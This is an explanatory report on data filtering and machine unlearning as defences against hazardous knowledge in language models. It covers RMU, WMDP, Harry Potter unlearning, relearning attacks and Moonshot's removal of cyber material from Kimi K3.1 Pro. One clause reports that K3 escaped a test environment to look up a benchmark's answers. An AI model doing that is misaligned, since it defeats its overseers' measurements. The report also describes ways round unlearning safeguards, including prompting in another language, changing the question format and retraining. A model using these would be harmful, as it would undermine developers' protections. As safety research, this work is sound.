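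Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare different things. Suppose a small unfiltered model knows 40 facts about a subject and its filtered twin knows 10, while a large unfiltered model knows 90 and its filtered twin knows 30. Filtering removes 30 facts from the small model and 60 from the large one, so it has a greater effect on the large model, but the large filtered model still knows three times as much as the small filtered one. Rathi and Radford's results are compatible with this pattern, since their filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Someone worried about misuse needs to know what the filtered model can do, and comparing it with an unfiltered model of the same size does not show that.

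None of these studies addressed the worry directly by leaving the same set of missed documents in the data, training increasingly large models on it, and testing them on the facts those documents contain. The filtering experiments that compare language models of several sizes stop at 5 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models all had 6.9 billion. These models are all far smaller than today's leading ones.

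### Related proteins

A study of protein language models reached similar conclusions about size. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, and these models learn to fill in missing letters much as ordinary language models learn to predict words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, removing progressively broader sets of viral proteins from the training data. The broadest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resembled the viral ones.

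Those relatives might act like derivative texts, since a model could learn about a removed protein from similar ones that remain. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on most tests of other proteins. The gap on viral proteins generally grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families, and the models did not make up for the missing data by learning from the others.

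Protein data is only partly comparable to web text. Two related proteins resemble each other because they share an ancestor, but neither is a restatement of the other, so a model has to infer what they have in common. In that respect, related proteins are more like Wikipedia's articles on medicine and chemistry than like a blog post that gives the moss's temperature directly.

Further training on the removed data restored most of the lost performance. This took modest resources, although larger models needed more. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

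## Unlearning a source and unlearning its content

Developers can only filter training data before training. If they discover the problem afterwards, they must either train a new model or change the existing one. Changing it takes far less compute. Pretraining Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, and Eldan and Russinovich (2023) reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that they made it forget the Harry Potter books in about one.

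### Forget sets and retain sets

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. A training goal then pulls the two apart. In the simplest version, which researchers call gradient difference, training minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

where each term on the right is the model's loss on one set. Lowering *L* makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and better at predicting the retain set. Other methods train the model to spread its probability evenly over all words when it reads the forget set, or to give up and say it doesn't know. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a second family that leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is answering.

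The obvious document to put in the forget set is the primary source, the botanist's paper. If the developer includes only that paper, the set leaves out the other 200 documents, and the model may have learned the moss's temperature mostly from those.

Unlearning the paper, unlike deleting it, could affect what the model learns from the gardening forum. Unlearning changes weights that all 201 documents helped to shape, so making "14" less likely after the paper's sentence could also make it less likely after a gardener's question. Or it could only make the model worse at predicting the paper's sentence. Forgetting can also spread too far, to other mosses or to temperatures in general.

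### The Harry Potter books

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to approximate a Llama 2 7B trained on everything except the books. Reversing the loss did not work well. In a sentence where Harry introduces himself, it would penalise the model for predicting "Harry" after "my name is", and the model would unlearn the phrase rather than the novels. They needed to train the model to predict the word that a model not trained on the books would predict.

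They estimated that word in two ways and combined them. First, GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with bland substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, and the original model continued the altered text. Second, they trained a copy of the model further on the forget set. Any word that this *reinforced* copy scored higher than the original did probably belonged to the books, so they pushed its score down:

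$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each *v* is a list of scores for the possible next tokens, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. They then trained the model to predict the highest-scoring token when given the original text.

The forget set contained the books themselves (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of machine-written discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them. About a third of it was derivative text, although the project is usually remembered as unlearning the books.

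For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts from random passages of the books, and Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's continuations for familiarity with the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. They also adapted 30 of these prompts so that the next word would reveal familiarity. On these, the average probability the model gave to words specific to the books fell from 24.4% to 0.6%. Scores on seven general tests dropped by at most 2.6 points.

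The model still leaked a few details of the books. Asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series. It also supplied "Mudblood", the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich note that all the leaks were Wikipedia-level knowledge that did not require having read the books. They suspect this knowledge came from text outside the forget set, such as text about merchandise and the theme park, but they could not check because they had no access to Llama's training data.

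They also released the model and invited others to break it. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter from ten prompts. In one, the model correctly explained that "muggle" comes from the series but named Terry Pratchett as the author. The same question had just produced a "harry harris series" by Jasper Fforde. Shostack concludes that the claim of effective erasure was too broad. Ten informal prompts are enough to support that conclusion, but they give little indication of how often the model leaks.

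Other evaluators changed the form of their questions. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian very easily brought out facts about the characters. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite Lynch and colleagues, who recovered information in several ways, including a simple change of question format. These failures appeared with prompts further from the wording of the forget set than Eldan and Russinovich's own 300, which were drawn from passages of the books.

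Whether the method removed too little or too much depends on its goal. The paper's abstract describes erasing the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content, and by that measure the method removed too little. But the stated objective was to imitate a model trained without the books. Such a model would still have been trained on Wikipedia and could identify Harry Potter, whereas the unlearned model called him "a British actor, writer, and director". By this measure, the method removed too much. Eldan and Russinovich warn that it may also erase what the model learned from the Wikipedia article, and suggest training the model on such texts again.

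### A forget set made of biology papers

Unusual names make fiction easier to unlearn. Dual-use science mostly lacks such names, and a developer who wants to remove it cares about the subject rather than any particular book. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces WMDP, the test from which O'Brien and colleagues took their biology questions, along with an unlearning method.

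*The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of something hazardous. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any too sensitive to publish.

The method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, text from the forget set produces large activations in a fixed random direction, which the later layers cannot make sense of. On the retain set, the activations have to stay where they were. The quantity to minimise, averaged over tokens, is

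$$\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t_r) - M_{\text{old}}(t_r) \rVert^2$$

where *M* gives the activations before or after unlearning, *t*<sub>f</sub> and *t*<sub>r</sub> are tokens from the forget and retain sets, *u* is the random direction, *c* its length, and α the weight on retaining.

For biology, the forget set consisted of the papers that the experts had used to write the questions, taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, it consisted of GitHub passages that a language model had rated as relevant. Li and colleagues had also prepared a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better with ordinary Wikipedia articles, because training on text too close to the forget set restored the knowledge the model was supposed to lose.

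| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | General knowledge before | General knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

RMU used a forget set made only of primary sources, yet it removed more than 80% of the amount by which each model's biology score exceeded the 25% expected from guessing. The models had presumably learned many of these facts from reviews, textbooks and web pages, so the forgetting must have spread from the papers to the subject. It also spread to harmless knowledge. An early version of RMU lowered Zephyr's introductory virology score from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its college biology score barely changed. The forget set seems to serve more to specify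 a topic for RMU to remove than to list documents.

The test favours the method because the questions and the forget set come from the same papers, so the result may not show a way around the problem of derivative texts. Li and colleagues partly checked for this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive, and accuracy fell about as far on these as on the public ones. But the withheld questions came out of the same writing process, and all of them were multiple-choice, so the experiment didn't test questions asked the way a forum user would ask them.

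*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for scrambling activations indiscriminately, and proposes disturbing only selected features so that neighbouring knowledge survives. That would reduce the damage to virology, but it might also narrow the spread of forgetting that made a forget set of papers sufficient.

### Facts that follow from other facts

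Even if a model loses a fact in every wording, it may retain other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that loses this fact could still infer it if it retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband.

They call a fact *deeply unlearned* if nobody can deduce it from what remains. Let *K* be the facts the model knew, *U* the facts it lost, *R* a set of rules such as "a husband's child is the wife's child", and Ω everything that follows from a set of facts under those rules. A method deeply unlearns the fact *k* if

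$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

There are usually several ways to achieve this. In the example, the model could lose the target fact along with either the marriage or Wyatt's father. Wu and colleagues therefore list many *minimal sets*, collections of facts whose loss is just enough. Their version of recall is the share of facts lost from the minimal set that the model came closest to losing in full. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

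The test world has 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Wu and colleagues taught it to four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent, which reverses the loss on the target, could remove the target itself with little other damage. Deep unlearning was much less successful, and no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B did best, with an average recall of 0.75 when the model had to keep at least 80% of the other facts. When recall had to be at least 0.8, the model kept 77% of them.

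A recall threshold of 0.8 is also lenient. By definition, unlearning only part of a minimal set leaves the target deducible, so only a recall of 1 counts as success.

Some of the recall probably reflects indiscriminate forgetting, since the methods received the target fact but no hint about which other facts implied it. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the Llama models, they had lost about 40% of the unrelated family facts, compared with less than 20% of the biographical ones. That looks like damage to everything resembling the target, including the premises. Wu and colleagues found that larger models did better and suggest that these models capture the connections between facts better, but their experiment does not test this directly.

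The measure also assumes that someone can extract the remaining facts and combine them. A model may not do this unprompted, as Balesni and colleagues found with invented couples. But a user can ask the model about Wyatt's father and then about Camila's husband, and combine the answers. Facts on the web are connected less neatly than those in a family tree, so it would be much harder to say which ones a developer should remove along with the moss's 14 °C.

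*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues that two common benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, do not test whether a model can reconstruct the target from related knowledge. Its method works backwards from the target to decide which supporting facts to sever. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) adds that models hold facts with varying certainty. A benchmark that assumes the model knew a fact well before unlearning can therefore overstate how much unlearning removed.

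### Facts that come back

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training simple probes on the activations of RMU models. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than mask the information. Deeb and Roger disagree, because a probe can detect only what is active while the model processes a question, and people have since used cleverly written prompts to get RMU models to reveal the knowledge.

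Their own test uses unrelated facts, such as the years of different twentieth-century events. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on some, and then test it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another, so if the model gets better at the rest, the answers must still have been in its weights.

They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient difference, to Llama 3 8B. The facts came from the list of events, a general exam and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The *recovery rate* is each unlearned model's score on the untrained facts divided by the original model's score after the same training. When unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge, this rate was at least 88% for the facts the model had learned in pretraining.

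The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes points from guessing. If the original model scored 60% on a four-option test, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which is still about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning did not help much either. On the list of events, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on other knowledge had collapsed to 25%, and the model still recovered the forgotten years.

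The exception was a set of invented people's birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. The difference may instead arise because the web had stated the real facts many times in many wordings, which is how Allen-Zhu and Li's models came to store facts in a usable form. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, including Wu and colleagues', may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

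Failing to recover the facts with Deeb and Roger's method would not prove that they were gone, since an unlearning method might hide each one in a different place. The test also doesn't suit skills, because nobody can divide an ability like writing code into unrelated parts.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

If the knowledge stays in the old weights, one remedy is to train a model with new weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model.

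The researchers first tested the best case for ordinary unlearning. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When given a little Korean text to train on, the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly. A student trained from random weights to match the same English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ in what they have stored.

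A developer in this position doesn't have an English-only teacher, so Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh one. The student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. A variant that uses less compute damages the unlearned model's weights with random noise instead of replacing them, then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest setting, it matched perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

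Korean and multiplication, Lee and colleagues' other example, are easy to separate from the rest of the data. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method again slowed relearning, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average and the overall trade-off was about the same as with rival methods. They attribute these results to the small amount of distillation they could run, equal to 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data. That may be right, but nobody has shown it at full scale.

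Distillation also doesn't repair a badly chosen forget set. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that never appears in them isn't passed on, but anything that still appears can be. If the teacher outputs "14 °C" in response to a gardener's question, a student trained on gardening text may well learn to do the same.

### Two standards of success

Suppose the botanist asks the developer to unlearn the moss paper, and afterwards the model still answers "14 °C". If the standard is that the model should behave as if it had never trained on the paper, this answer is correct, because a model trained without the paper would still learn the temperature from the other 200 documents. A method that removed the temperature too would have removed too much. If the standard is instead that the model should lack the fact, unlearning failed.

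The first standard comes from privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and researchers took this to mean removing one person's records from a model without retraining it. They call retraining without those records the "gold standard". In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that retraining removes particular pieces of data but not what the model can infer from the remaining data, so it guarantees little about what the model will produce.

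CommonCanvas is an image generator whose developers left unlicensed copyrighted images out of its training data. It can still produce Mickey Mouse, even though he appears in that data only in people's personal photographs. A model can learn the cartoon from those photographs, just as it can learn the paper's content from the gardening forum.

A developer could also remove derivative material, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can say where to stop. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would still leave pictures of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also ruin the model for many other uses.

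Part of the disagreement is about what the hypothetical retrained model was trained on. In privacy research, the model never saw particular records. Lee and colleagues define it as a model trained after perfectly filtering out all content directly related to the unwanted capability, including derivative texts. Their definition brings the two standards much closer together, but only by assuming that someone has already drawn the boundary, which Bogen and colleagues consider very hard to do.

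Deeb and Roger avoid the boundary by defining success through the answer. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the information if the final weights would be no different, apart from chance, had the answer been the other year. In symbols, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, *U*(θ), and the answer, *Y*, is zero:

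$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Retraining without the organisation's founding documents would fail this test. If the year in those documents were 1949, encyclopedias and newspapers would give the same year, and the weights would still reflect it. Deeb and Roger concede that their standard may be stricter than safety requires, since information that is hard enough to reach might be harmless in practice. They prefer it because developers tend to overestimate how hard their models are to break.

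The right standard for unlearning depends on who wants the removal and why. Bogen and colleagues point out that if a law requires a developer to remove a particular record from the training data, making the model less likely to repeat that record would probably not comply. Similarly, a publisher's objection to unlicensed use of an article still stands if other sites cover the same event. Someone worried about weapons wants the model to be unable to provide a method, regardless of where it learned it.

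Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even a model that meets the stricter standard can use the unlearned knowledge as before if a user includes it in the prompt. They conclude that developers will need to filter the model's inputs and outputs however well the unlearning works. Bogen and colleagues extend the point to partial information. A model retrained without one patient's records might still infer that patient's illness by combining an address and age in the prompt with what it learned from data about similar people.

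The argument counts against the many researchers and organisations who, according to Bogen and colleagues, have assumed that unlearning could solve such problems on its own. It counts less against Li and colleagues, who present RMU as one measure among several, alongside restricted access to the full model and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The argument is also weaker when the user doesn't have the missing text and so can't paste it in. But a derivative text that a filter or forget set missed, such as a forum post, is usually still on the web, where the user, or a model with a search tool, can find it.

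## What developers report about filtered models, and why hacking skill persists

Most of the filtered models described so far exist only for research. Filtering also affects what the models in everyday use learn, but only their developers can describe that filtering.

An outsider judging that filtering needs to know what the developer counted as unwanted, which sources and training stages it searched, how much it deleted, and how the same model would have performed without the deletion. O'Brien and colleagues published nearly all of this for their research models. Companies usually publish much less about the models they release. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed.

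Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it used no text written by language models in pretraining its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove such text from the material it collected. It also avoided open-source training datasets. These rules exclude machine-written restatements like those in Nemotron-CC but keep a forum user's explanation of the same page. The rules sort text by who or what wrote it, so they can't establish whether the model lacks a particular kind of knowledge. In mid-training, Microsoft put more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Four months later, Moonshot reported that its own model had picked up hacking skills partly during mid-training.

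Some secrecy is defensible, since a list of deleted documents would show anyone seeking the knowledge what to read. Developers could publish how many documents a filter removed and how the model's scores changed with much less risk.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without cyber material

Moonshot AI did publish a change in scores when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. This included large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that succeeded more likely.

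As this training grew, the model got steadily better at exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider make software do things its owners never intended. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The company said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

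Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing with the software's defences switched on. Constantin (2026) gives four scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

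| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyber material | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had only 21 tasks. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cyber material was removed. The sampling error on each score would be six to nine points, so the 9.5-point drop could be chance, but the true effect could also be twice as large. The improvement over K3 is much more certain, because ten extra tasks out of 21 are far too many to attribute to chance.

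Maier calls this a rare comparison with and without removal and notes that the announcement contains no other information about the training data. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much text the company removed or how it decided what counted as security-related.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or models can practise attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range. No open-weight model had reached this level before.

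AISI's result is consistent with Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But comparing an open release with the most capable models overall is a lenient test, because the developer of a closed model can monitor users and cut them off. Even with the cyber material removed, K3.1 Pro raised the level of hacking skill available without those controls.

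### Where the remaining skill came from

K3 solved seven tasks, and the version of K3.1 Pro trained with the cyber material solved 19. If the security text and exercises explained the whole improvement, removing them should have brought the score back to around seven. The released model still solved ten of the twelve extra tasks. Either Moonshot failed to remove most of the relevant material, or ordinary coding practice supplied most of the skill.

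The test makes the second explanation plausible. Programmers learn to read unfamiliar code, follow what a program does with its input, and work out why it crashed, and these skills also help in exploiting a flaw. The test gives the model the source code and a hint, so the model doesn't need to have read about the flaw. The flaws were also recent, so the training data probably contained few write-ups of them. A model with web access might still find one, and K3 had already escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

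Derivative texts are a weaker explanation for the improvement over K3. Both models share K3's pretraining, so K3 had already been trained on any textbooks, forum posts and security blogs in that data when it solved only seven tasks. The improvement came from something in the later training.

But the later training may have worked by making existing knowledge usable, as varied biographies of other people did for Allen-Zhu and Li's model. K3 may have been trained on many explanations of how attacks work but been unable to apply them until it trained on thousands of coding exercises. If so, its hacking skill did depend on derivative texts, and Moonshot removed security material too late to prevent the model from learning from them.

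Moonshot's comparison cannot settle this, because both versions started from the same pretrained model and Moonshot removed text and practice at the same time. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but security exercises are practice in something close to hacking, and losing them may account for the whole drop.

Separating these influences would require training four models from scratch with the same general coding practice. One would also get security texts, one security exercises, one both and one neither. If the model with neither solved most of the tasks, general skill would be the explanation. If only the models with the texts did, the texts would matter. Training four models the size of K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, would be very expensive, and small models might not solve any of the tasks.

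There is some evidence that general coding skill isn't enough to give a model equally strong hacking skill. AISI and CAISI, the AI centre at the U.S. standards agency NIST, tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In the results NIST published, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable U.S. models reached step 28.5, even though K3 had done well on general benchmarks.

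One possible reason is that K3 saw too little cyber material. The U.S. government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so those outputs would contain plenty of programming and little hacking. K3 would then have been filtered by accident, leaving it weak in the area the classifiers blocked. But this explanation rests on an allegation, and K3 may instead have had too little practice at long tasks of any kind. K3.1 Pro's progress fits this alternative better, since Moonshot gave it much more practice after removing the cyber material.

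Alibaba's security lab evidently thinks specialised training is worthwhile. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model for which the lab generated training data on a large scale, then combined further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Moonshot's result, because general practice could provide most of the skill and specialised data the rest, which would still be useful to a company selling security tools.

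### Specific findings and immediate feedback

Filtering brought O'Brien and colleagues' model down to chance on the biology completion test, while Moonshot's filtered model still solved 81% of its exploit tasks. Much of this contrast comes from differences in experimental design. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pretraining and had a fairly small model answer from memory. Moonshot filtered only the later stages, and its much larger model could read the source code and try things out.

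The subjects differ too. Nobody can deduce from general botany that the moss opens its capsules at 14 °C, so someone had to grow the moss and observe it. A model that had seen none of the 201 documents could list every plausible temperature, including 14 °C, but could not identify the right one.

Source code largely determines what a program does, so a skilled enough reader can find in the code much of what a write-up explains about a flaw. The reader can also run the code to test an idea, often learning within seconds whether it worked.

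That feedback makes a weak ability go a long way. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 20 attempts 88% of the time. Guessing the moss's temperature 20 times doesn't help in the same way, because nothing happens when a guess is correct.

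The formula also shows roughly how repeated attempts hide the effect of removal. If all of Moonshot's tasks were equally hard, solving 81.0% within three attempts would mean solving about 43% on a single attempt, and 90.5% would mean about 54%. With ten attempts, both versions would solve more than 99%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model might never solve the hardest ones, so the ten-attempt figures are too high for both versions. Still, removal probably matters less to someone who can make many attempts than to someone who asks once.

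Biology and hacking both require facts and skill. Attacking a device may depend on an undocumented quirk, with no source code to reveal it. Biologists need skill to recognise why an experiment failed, and a model connected to a growth chamber and a camera could find the 14 °C itself, given the moss and a few weeks. Removal should work best for knowledge that is slow or expensive to rediscover, which is true of a lot of laboratory biology but not of a lot of work on open-source software.

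### Advisories, write-ups and the cost to defenders

The texts that a cyber filter targets are mostly derivative. People who discover a flaw in widely used software often report it privately to its maintainers, who then publish a corrected version and an advisory, a short notice of which versions have the flaw and how serious it is. Databases copy the notice, news sites summarise it, and security researchers publish explanations of what went wrong. If the private report is the primary source, it may never have been on the web, in which case a developer trying to remove it would find nothing to delete, while dozens of restatements remained in the data.

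The correction also carries the knowledge, because anyone can compare the old and new code of open-source software, and the difference points to the flaw even if nobody describes it. The two versions together imply something that neither states, like the table of temperatures and the walker's diary in the moss example. A filter that looks for security terms could easily pass both. Deliberately removing corrections would delete much of the record of how programmers fix their mistakes, which a coding model needs.

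Advisories and write-ups exist mainly to help defenders. An administrator reads an advisory to find out what to update, and a programmer reads a write-up to avoid repeating the mistake it describes. A model trained without these texts might recommend a software version with a known flaw, or overlook a familiar mistake when reviewing code.

Defenders value such material. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Microsoft built its MAI-Cyber-1-Flash model on decades of internal security data and keeps training it as new vulnerabilities and exploits appear. The model handles 90% of routine scanning for flaws and leaves the most complex cases to a more expensive model. A hospital or a small software company has no such archive and has to rely on public texts or models trained on them.

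Baptista reports that Moonshot similarly argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The removal works against this aim to some extent, because defenders also have to find a flaw before they can fix it. If the removal really lowered the model's score by only two tasks out of 21, it may have done little harm to defenders too, but an exploit test is a poor way to find out. A better test would give both versions of K3.1 Pro a set of flawed programs to repair.

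Filtering could even hurt defenders more than attackers. It is good at keeping specific facts out of a model, such as which versions of a program have a known flaw, but the skill of finding new flaws seems largely to survive. A thorough filter might therefore produce a model that can't tell an administrator which version is safe but can still work out how to attack the old one. A search tool would solve most of the administrator's problem, since the advisories are still online, but an attacker could use the same tool to read them.

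Regulators can separate malware generation from vulnerability discovery more easily than a text filter can. Baptista describes China's draft export controls of October 2026, which would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI but only restrict AI tools that discover vulnerabilities.

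## What biosecurity and cyber tests can show about missing knowledge

Moonshot's exploit tasks and the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used both measure the effect of a removal by the model's score afterwards. How much that score shows about missing knowledge depends on the test.

### Guessing from the answer options

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, probably because question writers qualify the right answer carefully to make it indisputable and take less care with the wrong ones. To remove such questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models only the answer options and dropped every question that the models still got right. That removed 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. Luck can't explain that many, because blind guessing would remove only about 25% even if all three models always made the same guess.

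The 868 remaining questions make a better test, but still an imperfect one. Some of the dropped questions were probably fair, because a model can sometimes pick the right option by recognizing it as the only true statement of the four, which takes knowledge. A model that relies on shortcuts may also score below 25% on the remaining questions. If the longest answer was right for all 405 dropped questions, a model that always chose it would score only about 21% on the other 868, so a model that partly relied on this shortcut could score 25% and still have a little real knowledge.

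The completion test, which hides the alternatives, ranks the answers by how probable the model finds their wording. Long answers would nearly always lose without a correction for length. One common way is to average over the answer's *n* tokens:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid \text{question},\, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. This format is harder to game, but it can miss knowledge the model would have worded differently.

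The model with the strong filter scored 24.4% on this test. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

With 1,076 questions, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, so the model's true accuracy could be as high as 27%. That would mean it knows about 30 of the answers, or almost 3%. The test is good evidence that the model lacks broad knowledge of the subject, but it can't rule out that the model knows a particular fact. Someone worried about a specific method would have to ask the model about it directly.

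### With the abstract in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote another test of whether a filtered model can use knowledge it is given. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and asked it to write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions had to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. Models took the test closed-book and also open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

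The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. An abstract is a summary, and databases often carry it separately from the paper. So, at least for these questions, a few sentences of restatement made up for the missing training documents.

Because Claude wrote each question so that the abstract contained the answer, the open-book version mainly tests reading comprehension, which the filter had left intact. The researchers also supplied the right abstract, whereas a user or a search tool would have to find it. Abstracts usually omit the practical detail needed to repeat an experiment, so a good open-book score doesn't mean the model could help someone repeat one.

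Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when the subject comes up, stopped models from using the abstracts, whether or not the researchers had also filtered the training data. But every defence failed when the researchers first trained the model further on the removed subject and then gave it the abstract.

### Whether filtering matters once models can search

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote on X in 2026 that the company had considered filtering training data to protect against chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right approach. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect, he wrote, and a filter broad enough to work would probably have made the models much less useful for science. He expected the problem to get worse as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they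 learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering out data that teaches this kind of research, but this did not provide enough assurance. The company prefers classifiers that detect dangerous requests and answers.

In a forum discussion of Wei's post, one commenter argued that even if a filter kept all the dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights and left all other knowledge intact, a model with a search tool could still look up what was missing. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to look it up or monitor what the model does. A developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter.

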